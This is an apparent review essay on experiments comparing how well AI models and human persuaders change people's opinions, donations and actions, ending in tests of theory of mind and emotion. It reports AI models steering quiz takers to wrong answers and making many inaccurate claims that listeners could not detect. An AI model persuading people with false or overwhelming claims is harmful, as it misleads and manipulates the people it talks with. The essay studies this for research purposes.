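Researchers measure how persuasive an AI is by having it talk with some participants and then comparing them with participants who didn't have the conversation. To find out whether the AI is more persuasive than people, they also need human persuaders to do the same task.

### How the experiments work

Each participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as that the government should allow more building on farmland, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then have a typed conversation with a persuader who argues for the statement, and afterwards they rate it again. Other participants, whom the researchers pick at random, have a conversation about something unrelated. Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 57 among people who talked with the persuader, and from 45 to 47 among people who talked about gardening. The persuasive effect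 is

(57 − 45) − (47 − 45) = 10 percentage points.

The researchers need the neutral conversation because ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. For example, if an experiment admits only people who hold a belief strongly, some of them will have given a higher rating than they usually would, and the average will tend to drop when they answer again. Random assignment makes such changes about equally common in both groups, so the subtraction removes them.

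An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the participants moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides. To compare the AI with people, an experiment also needs human persuaders who argue for the same statements with similar participants. A lead over people who have no skill or no reason to try would still not be very informative, and much of the progress in these experiments has come from finding better human opponents.

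### Early results

The first comparisons found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI and human persuaders did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

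Early tests of language models mostly used short messages instead of conversations. Three of the seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, had people read fewer than 200 words by an early model, such as GPT-3, or by a human. The studies covered vaccination, public policy and propaganda. The vaccination study measured only how persuasive people thought the messages were, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate how much a message changes anyone's mind.

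Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had failed because a short message can't respond to the reader's own reasons. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can easily miss the evidence that convinced a particular person. Many psychologists had instead thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

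In the experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a short statement, and participants rated their belief in that statement from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. People in the comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

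Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. These figures are from the original paper; in September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported. The overall reduction in belief is still about 20%.

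Participants knew they were talking to an AI, which might have made them easier or harder to persuade. It probably made little difference, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think the AI is human. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect either.

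These results show that an AI can shift beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost immovable, but the experiments had no human persuaders, so we can't conclude that an AI does this better than a person. A well-informed friend might have done as well in an eight-minute conversation, although few people have a friend who knows many conspiracy theories in detail.

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in which AI models argued for political candidates in conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such conversations "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions". The result held under three electoral systems, so it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one campaign. But Nature Asia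 (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is not yet known whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, and most of them have not agreed to talk to a chatbot.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the AI models' success mainly to the number of factual claims they made, some of which were wrong. Human campaigners also make factual claims, so a comparison with them would be needed to show whether the models' claims were more effective.

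### Debating with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers told each participant which side to argue. In half the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

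When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no data. Evenly matched persuaders would have odds of 1 to 1, so odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 did better in about 64% (1.81/2.81) of the cases in which one persuader did better.

When GPT-4 had no data about the person it was trying to persuade, its odds of success were 22% higher than a human's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether GPT-4 was better than people without the data. Having the data did not measurably help human opponents.

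There is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was persuasive because it tailored its arguments. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was barely statistically significant. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared tailored AI messages with generic ones on controversial American political issues and found that the tailored ones were not clearly more persuasive.

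Participants had to argue for one side of the debate, and people who argue for a position often come to hold it more firmly. On average, this happened in every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with access to participants' personal data. GPT-4's lead over human opponents therefore came partly from people moving further from their human opponents' position. Those opponents were ordinary participants who earned nothing extra for changing anyone's mind.

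### Paying people to persuade

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to persuade. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during each question with either a human persuader or Claude. The researchers told the persuader which answer to argue for, and chose the wrong one about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for.

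With Claude as the persuader, 67.5% of quiz takers' answers matched the one it argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Some of those answers would have been the same without a persuader, so it helps to compare how often quiz takers were right with and without one.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
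| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude swayed quiz takers more than human persuaders did, toward both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger when it was misleading them. Claude led by about 13 points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders did as well at the end of the quiz as at the start. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers became less willing to follow the AI after they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, as if they had learned not to trust it. Confidently rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made no significant difference.

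The result also depended on the model. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3's overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment was small enough to be due to chance, though the model was significantly better at arguing for wrong answers. Despite the payment, the human persuaders wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so the comparison does not show how persuasive people can be at their best.

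### An average of zero

By late 2025, Hölbling and colleagues had combined the seven direct comparisons that met their criteria, including Salvi's and Liu's. Together, the studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 separate estimates. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers expressed each result in standard deviations. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a difference of 0.02, the average person who heard from an AI would be more persuaded than about 51% of those who heard from a human.

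Results varied widely between studies, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation was due to real differences rather than chance. In one analysis, AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis fitted six parameters to only 12 estimates, so the pattern could easily be accidental, as they acknowledge.

Five of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single messages that could not respond to the reader. The search for studies ended in May 2025. An average of the results of every chess program from 1960 to 1997 against strong human players would have shown a clear human advantage and been a poor guide to Deep Blue. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of the early experiments, but it cannot show how the best models compare with the best people, because none of the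 seven studies tested people chosen for their skill at persuasion.

### Against experts

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to find the strongest human persuaders they could. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of AI) and several universities, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their designs and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

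The first three experiments measured participants' agreement with ten statements about British policy. As participants arrived, a web application matched each one with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The two sides took turns writing, and half the persuasive conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their instructions were to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's earlier research.

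The human persuaders came from five groups:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 members of the public, recruited through the research website Prolific to represent the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth got a £10 bonus. They had no time to prepare.
- **Selected laypeople** were 87 of the best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The tournament itself gave them about 13 practice conversations. They earned £24 an hour, competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and got a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8, that depended on how well they did compared with the AI.
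- **Professional canvassers** were 19 people from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, saw the statements a week in advance and competed for the same prizes.
- **Elite debaters** were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. Four had been world champions. They earned £30 an hour plus the same kinds of prizes and bonuses as the selected laypeople. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and held about five practice conversations.
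- **Coached debaters** were 43 of the elite debaters, who returned for the second experiment after about eight hours of training against the AI that had beaten them.

The debaters also chose the ten statements that everyone argued for. They voted for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, so any advantage from the choice should have gone to them.

| Persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) |
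|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13.9 |

The AI's figure is its average over the first two experiments. In an analysis that pools the first three, the figure is about a point lower, and the AI leads the elite debaters by 4.6 points, give or take about 1.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the lead. This lead is somewhat larger than the elite debaters' own lead over random laypeople, which was 3.6 points.

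Training did not help the debaters much. The coaching software let them talk with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. It also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. But the researchers estimated the improvement at only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Players of some board games have improved by studying the programs that beat them, but eight hours is a short time to do the same. A debater who practised against the AI for a year might learn more.

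The AI had a significant lead on all ten statements, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly all of the 49 subgroups of participants the researchers examined. The lead was larger among people who disagreed with the statement at the start. It was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 for those three-quarters of the way up. This may simply be because someone who already agrees has less room to move. The lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less.

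Dropouts might also explain the AI's advantage. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each experiment left before giving their final answer, and in the first two experiments fewer people left conversations with the AI than with humans. If the people who left human persuaders were the ones being persuaded most, the AI would look better than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under the assumptions about dropouts least favourable to the AI, and the AI was still more persuasive.

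### How much human persuaders differ

A few people could have matched the AI even if their group's average was lower, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, including two for each coached debater, one from before the training and one from after. None was higher than the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points.

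These estimates are imprecise because each persuader had only a few conversations. An elite debater had about 18. If the changes in listeners' ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 18 changes would have a standard error of 20/√18, or 4.7 points, so some debaters would appear to match the AI through luck alone. The researchers allowed for this by adjusting each estimate towards the average of the persuader's group, with the largest adjustments where the data were weakest. The claim that nobody beat the AI is about these adjusted estimates.

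They also repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Three of the 318 raw estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, the test would have produced about 16 such results by chance. This supports the same conclusion, but the test could have missed an exceptional persuader whose 18 conversations happened to go badly.

Persuaders within each group seem to have differed very little in skill. The researchers estimated the standard deviation across the groups at about 0.7 points. Among the elite debaters, they could detect no differences beyond chance, so a world champion was apparently about as persuasive in this setting as a semi-finalist. The researchers' model gives a new persuader from any of the groups less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI. That figure assumes that skill follows a bell curve, an assumption that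 is least reliable for the rare people at the top.

The tournament may have made people more persuasive as well as identifying those who already were. If ordinary people differ in persuasive skill by only 0.7 points, picking out the best tenth without error would raise the average by about 1.2 points, but the selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than the random ones. Some of the difference probably came from practice and better pay.

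The human range in this kind of persuasion therefore looks narrow, at least among the people in these experiments. In Yudkowsky's picture, the village idiot and Einstein would sit close together on this scale, and a steadily improving AI would quickly pass from one to the other. But we cannot use the earlier studies to determine when AI crossed this range, because they used different tasks and weaker human opponents. Although people differed little, the task leaves room for greater skill, since the AI scored well above all of them.

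### Asking for money

An appeal may change the opinions people express but have little effect on what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this had happened in earlier work with AI, so their fourth experiment involved asking people for money.

The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, for £140 an hour and the same prizes. Participants talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a non-political topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

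Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21 pence a person, while talking with a canvasser raised them by 6.6%, or about 7 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with Claude than after talking with a canvasser, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

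The test was fair in that the canvassers were raising money for a cause their firm knew well, but the task differed from their usual work. The firm's donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money, while participants in the experiment were deciding whether to keep a pound they had just been promised. A canvasser's most valuable skill may be getting a stranger to stop, listen and agree to a larger sum, and the experiment gave them no chance to use it.

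### What "more persuasive than experts" means

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the revised version of their paper a narrower title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but their result is narrower still. In private, typed conversations of about 15 minutes between strangers, leading AI models raised people's stated agreement with a policy by four to six points more, on average, than the debaters and canvassers did. In a separate test, one model persuaded people to give away about three times as much of a £1 bonus.

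The experts in these comparisons did not include politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, any of whom might do better than debaters, who train to impress judges. The canvassers come closest to these groups, but most of their experience was presumably in speaking, not typing. None of the experiments tested AI against people face to face, where a human persuader can also use their voice, face and reputation. The medium may matter less than one would expect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video added little to the persuasiveness of political messages.

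Some of the rules also held the human persuaders back. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept them from using another AI's words, but a professional campaigner who answers messages would keep a file of good answers. The rules matter because speed seems to have been a large part of the AI's advantage. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like superiority in speed than in quality.

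The listeners were volunteers who were paid about £12 an hour. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, and that person is free to walk away or ask a friend. A doctor or a sister may also have more influence than any stranger because the listener already trusts her, and the AI did not have to compete with anyone like that.

Superhuman social skill would require much more than these experiments tested. The persuaders only had to argue for a position someone else had given them, and in the policy experiments the debaters had picked positions that were easy to defend. The persuaders did not have to work out whom to approach or what the other person secretly wanted, and they had nothing to bargain over. Nobody argued for the other side. If a debater and an AI had argued against each other in front of the same listener, the debater could have pointed out the AI's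 mistakes, and the listener might have found a 50-word reply more convincing than a 300-word one.

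## What makes AI persuasive and how long the effect lasts

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI may have won because it understood its readers better, or only because it gave them far more to read. The result would be evidence of the social insight people expect from a superintelligence only if the first explanation is right.

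### An AI slowed to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the second explanation by limiting the AI's throughput, the amount of text it produced in a given time. In their second experiment, some participants talked with an AI that had to match the elite debaters' message length and speed. The software held back each reply for about 92 seconds. Length was harder to limit because models told to write 51 words often wrote more or fewer, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its overall average back to 51. For example, a model that had averaged 61 words over the first half of its conversations would get a new target of 41. The limited AI averaged 55 words per message overall.

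The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points without the limits to 0.0 with them (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers assigned participants to the two versions at random, so the limits must have caused the drop. Listeners did not lose patience with the slower AI, since its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the fast one.

Conversations with the coached debaters lasted only 4.7 turns. Multiplying turns by message length gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the limited AI and roughly 280 for the debaters. Both had the same effect on listeners, so the AI was no more persuasive per word than the debaters.

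The test may underrate what an AI could do at human speed. Human debaters used their 95 seconds to think and type, while the software just delayed the AI's replies. An AI that spent the time drafting many replies and picking the best one might have done better. The AI also had instructions to rely on information, which probably works better in long messages than in short ones. And because the researchers limited length and speed together, we can't tell which limit mattered more.

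### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think that long, fast messages persuade because they contain more facts, or what sound like facts. They used an automated system to find every checkable claim, such as a figure for how much rents have risen, and check it on the web. Claim density, the number of these claims per conversation, was about 37 for the unlimited AI and about 12 for the limited AI.

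The first two experiments had 13 conditions, including four groups of human persuaders. Claim density, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. It predicted the effect better than word count did. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

Listeners' ratings support the same conclusion. When the researchers limited the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. Listeners also found the slower AI more human.

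In a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If that increase accounts for the whole 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. At that rate, going from 37 claims to 74 would add 2.6 points, and going from 37 to 148 would add 5.2.

People would run out of time and attention well before that. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about 8 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At the same number of words per claim, a conversation with 148 claims would take more than half an hour to read. Many people would skim or leave, and the claims they didn't read couldn't persuade them. A faster machine can't fix this, because the time is spent on reading.

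### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation across 13 conditions cannot prove that making more claims causes persuasion, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself. The conditions with more claims also had longer messages, faster replies and probably persuaders who knew more about the subject. Even the experiment with the limited AI changed length, speed and claims at once. The correlation was equally strong among human persuaders alone, but with only four data points, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

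The coached debaters don't fit the theory well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so they must have made fewer than five. The limited AI made about 12 and only tied with them. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, it should have beaten them by more than 3 points. The debaters probably chose better claims or made each one more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims might persuade more, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a listener finds convincing. Or listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the second reason is right, a persuader who understood the listener could choose the convincing argument at once and leave out the rest, so there would be room for a much better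 persuader than today's AI.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The instructions to rely on information came from an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The study varied several features of the models to see how much each added to the persuasive effect.

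| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several drafts, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructions to rely on information | 2.3 |
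| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

The first row shows the effect of model size. The best models of the time had an effect of about 10.6 points. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, reaching 20 points by increasing computing power alone would take about 800,000 times as much. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, perhaps because companies train their models so differently after the initial stage.

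This later training made more difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies each time, and the software sent the one predicted to move the listener most. Their preprint reports that this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

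The second model is a crude version of the simulated listener that a self-improving AI would need. It helped, but it first required tens of thousands of real conversations, and it helped commercial models much less.

Personal data did little to make the models more persuasive. The researchers gave models a listener's opinion and the reasons for it, and also trained models on such data together with details like age and political party, but no method added more than a point. If AI persuaded people by understanding each of them individually, we would expect a larger gain. But a model in a conversation can already read what the listener writes, so the extra data may have added little new information.

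The two instructions that seem to require the most social insight were among the least effective. One was to appeal to the listener's own moral values, and the other was to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The later experiments with human persuaders give little sign that these techniques work better for people than for AI. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

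### Persuasive and less accurate

In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to rely on information. The change in training that made this version more persuasive than the older one also made it about 13 percentage points less accurate.

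Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, training and instructions would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims, not the reason for the AI's success. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the later experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well than all claims together (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). So false claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones.

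Listeners could hardly tell false claims from true ones. There was a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

This makes it harder to classify what the AI was doing as persuasion or manipulation. A listener could check any one of the 37 claims, but nobody can check all of them in a quarter of an hour. A persuader that relies on this comes close to manipulation, even if it never intends to deceive. The problem is not unique to AI. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so.

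### Newer models

The advice to rely on information may already be out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instructions on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the American minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. Overall, the instructions gave no advantage over simply telling a model to persuade.

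The average hid large differences between models. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people who supported its side by 17 percentage points with the plain instructions and by 20 when told to use information. For GPT-5, the figure fell from 20 to 11.

Chen and colleagues then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using named sources and numbers had no detectable association with how far people's opinions moved. Urging the listener to do something, such as phone their representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, while contradicting the listener was associated with smaller changes. These associations may not reflect the effects of the strategies, because a model may urge people to act when they are already changing their minds and contradict them when they aren't.

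These results weaken the theory about claim density but don't directly refute it, since a message can contain many checkable claims without naming a source or giving a number. Lin and colleagues' election study had given the theory some support, because models were less persuasive when forbidden to use facts. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban may have made the models worse at conversation in general.

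### Opinions and actions

Dense information also seems to be a poor way to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing required a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, talking with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

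The researchers compared eight strategies in that experiment. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective at changing their opinions of the petition but the least effective at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the strategies raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the effect on opinions was not significantly correlated with the effect on signing.

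One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it and needed prompting to sign. Someone who wants people to act may therefore do better to find those who already agree than to try to persuade opponents.

Claim density can't explain this kind of success, so the limited AI's tie with the debaters may not carry over to it. In the fundraising experiment, Claude increased donations more than the canvassers did, but the researchers did not test a slower version. Speed may have mattered less there and skill at motivating people may have mattered more.

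### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Effect at the time (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically detectable, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, while the human persuaders' remaining effect was not detectable. About four and a half months after their first chance to donate, people who had talked with the fundraisers got another £1 and could again give some of it away. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

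The lasting effect on opinions is evidence that people were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also counts against the explanation that the AI was more persuasive than humans because its long, fast messages overwhelmed people before they could think of objections. Opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

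Most of the fading probably happens early. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 15% remained in the later experiments. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

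On other subjects, how long the effect lasts varies. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the warmth had faded within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI conversation made people more willing to admit they might be wrong, and that the effect had not shrunk after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), changes in moral judgement also lasted two weeks, though the study had only about 50 participants. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that their effect on conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months. People hear about party politics every day but may seldom hear anyone discuss their favourite conspiracy theory, which could explain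 why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than the warmth towards Republicans.

A persuader who wants to keep an opinion changed may have to keep talking. This would favour AI, which can easily hold the same conversation every month. But nobody has yet shown that the effects of repeated conversations add up, and the second conversation may have a much smaller effect than the first.

### Is there a ceiling?

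There must be some limit to how far a conversation can move people, if only because the scale ends at 100, but the best current AI is not close to it. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, so about half still did not. After talking with human persuaders, 24–34% supported it, depending on the group of persuaders.

Some people may be impossible to persuade in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mention psychological theories that people are good at guarding against influence, which would put hard limits on further gains in AI persuasiveness. The weak effect of model size and readers' limited attention both fit this view. The expert experiments might fit it too, since the AI's effect in them was about 13.9 points, no higher than the 15.9 points the team had estimated for the best combination a year earlier. But the two studies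 used different issues and participants, and the later one did not use the special training. The limit could be just above what present systems achieve or far beyond it.

### Speed or insight

The slowed-down experiment may explain the AI's advantage without making it less real. Bostrom counts speed as one form of superintelligence, and outside an experiment an AI won't have to wait 92 seconds before it replies. Chess programs also beat people partly by examining far more positions than a person can. If a machine can recall and write down more relevant facts in a second than a champion debater can in a minute and a half, it has a superhuman ability that is useful for persuasion.

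The other reading is that the experiments show little about understanding people. At human speed, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, which is impressive but within the human range. Personal data hardly helped it, and appeals to people's values did worse than a plain instruction. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports an optimistic version of this view from the psychologist Tom Stafford, who thinks people's willingness to be persuaded by facts speaks well of human reasonableness. His case is weakened because listeners were not good at noticing which of the claims were false.

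For typed conversations about policy, the second reading fits the evidence better. The models' advantage disappeared when both sides wrote at the same speed, whereas a gap as large as the one between people and chimpanzees would have remained. But the result applies only to the models in that experiment. If a later model beats coached debaters while limited to 55 words every 92 seconds, the amount of text will no longer explain its lead.

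## Tests of reading, negotiating with and deceiving people

The persuasion experiments gave little sign that AI's advantage comes from understanding people. Other researchers have tested that understanding more directly, along with AI's ability to recognise emotions, pass as human, bargain and manipulate. Language models now outscore the average person on some of these tests, but on others they do worse than an ordinary player of a party game.

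### False beliefs

In one false-belief task, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The question is what she thinks is in the bag, and the right answer is "chocolate". Another false-belief task asks children where someone will look for a toy.

Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) tested language models on 40 such tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

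A model's score on false-belief tests depends heavily on how they are marked. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites an early result from Kosinski in which the older GPT-3.5 scored 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old. The published version of Kosinski's study gave a model credit for a task only if it answered eight variants of the story correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true, and GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks.

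James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wider range of tests in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched people at recognizing when someone holds a false belief, and did better at understanding irony and other remarks not meant literally.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that such results could be fragile. He made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn and the label should not mislead her. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but failed many of the altered ones, as if it were repeating the usual ending of a familiar story. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the survey reports that many open models also fail after trivial changes to a task. A newer model's success on Ullman's own examples would not prove much, because his paper may have been in its training data.

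*Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a model reads the whole story, including the parts the character does not know, so it can be hard to tell whether an answer reflects the character's belief or the model's own information. The study therefore used a task in which the model had to work out what a speaker with a false belief meant, and then choose the right action. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the red box holds the biscuits may ask for the red box when she wants a biscuit. People routinely take account of what a speaker believes, but GPT-4 often chose an action without doing so properly.

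### Emotions

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Typical questions describe a situation and ask what someone in it is feeling or how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for humans.

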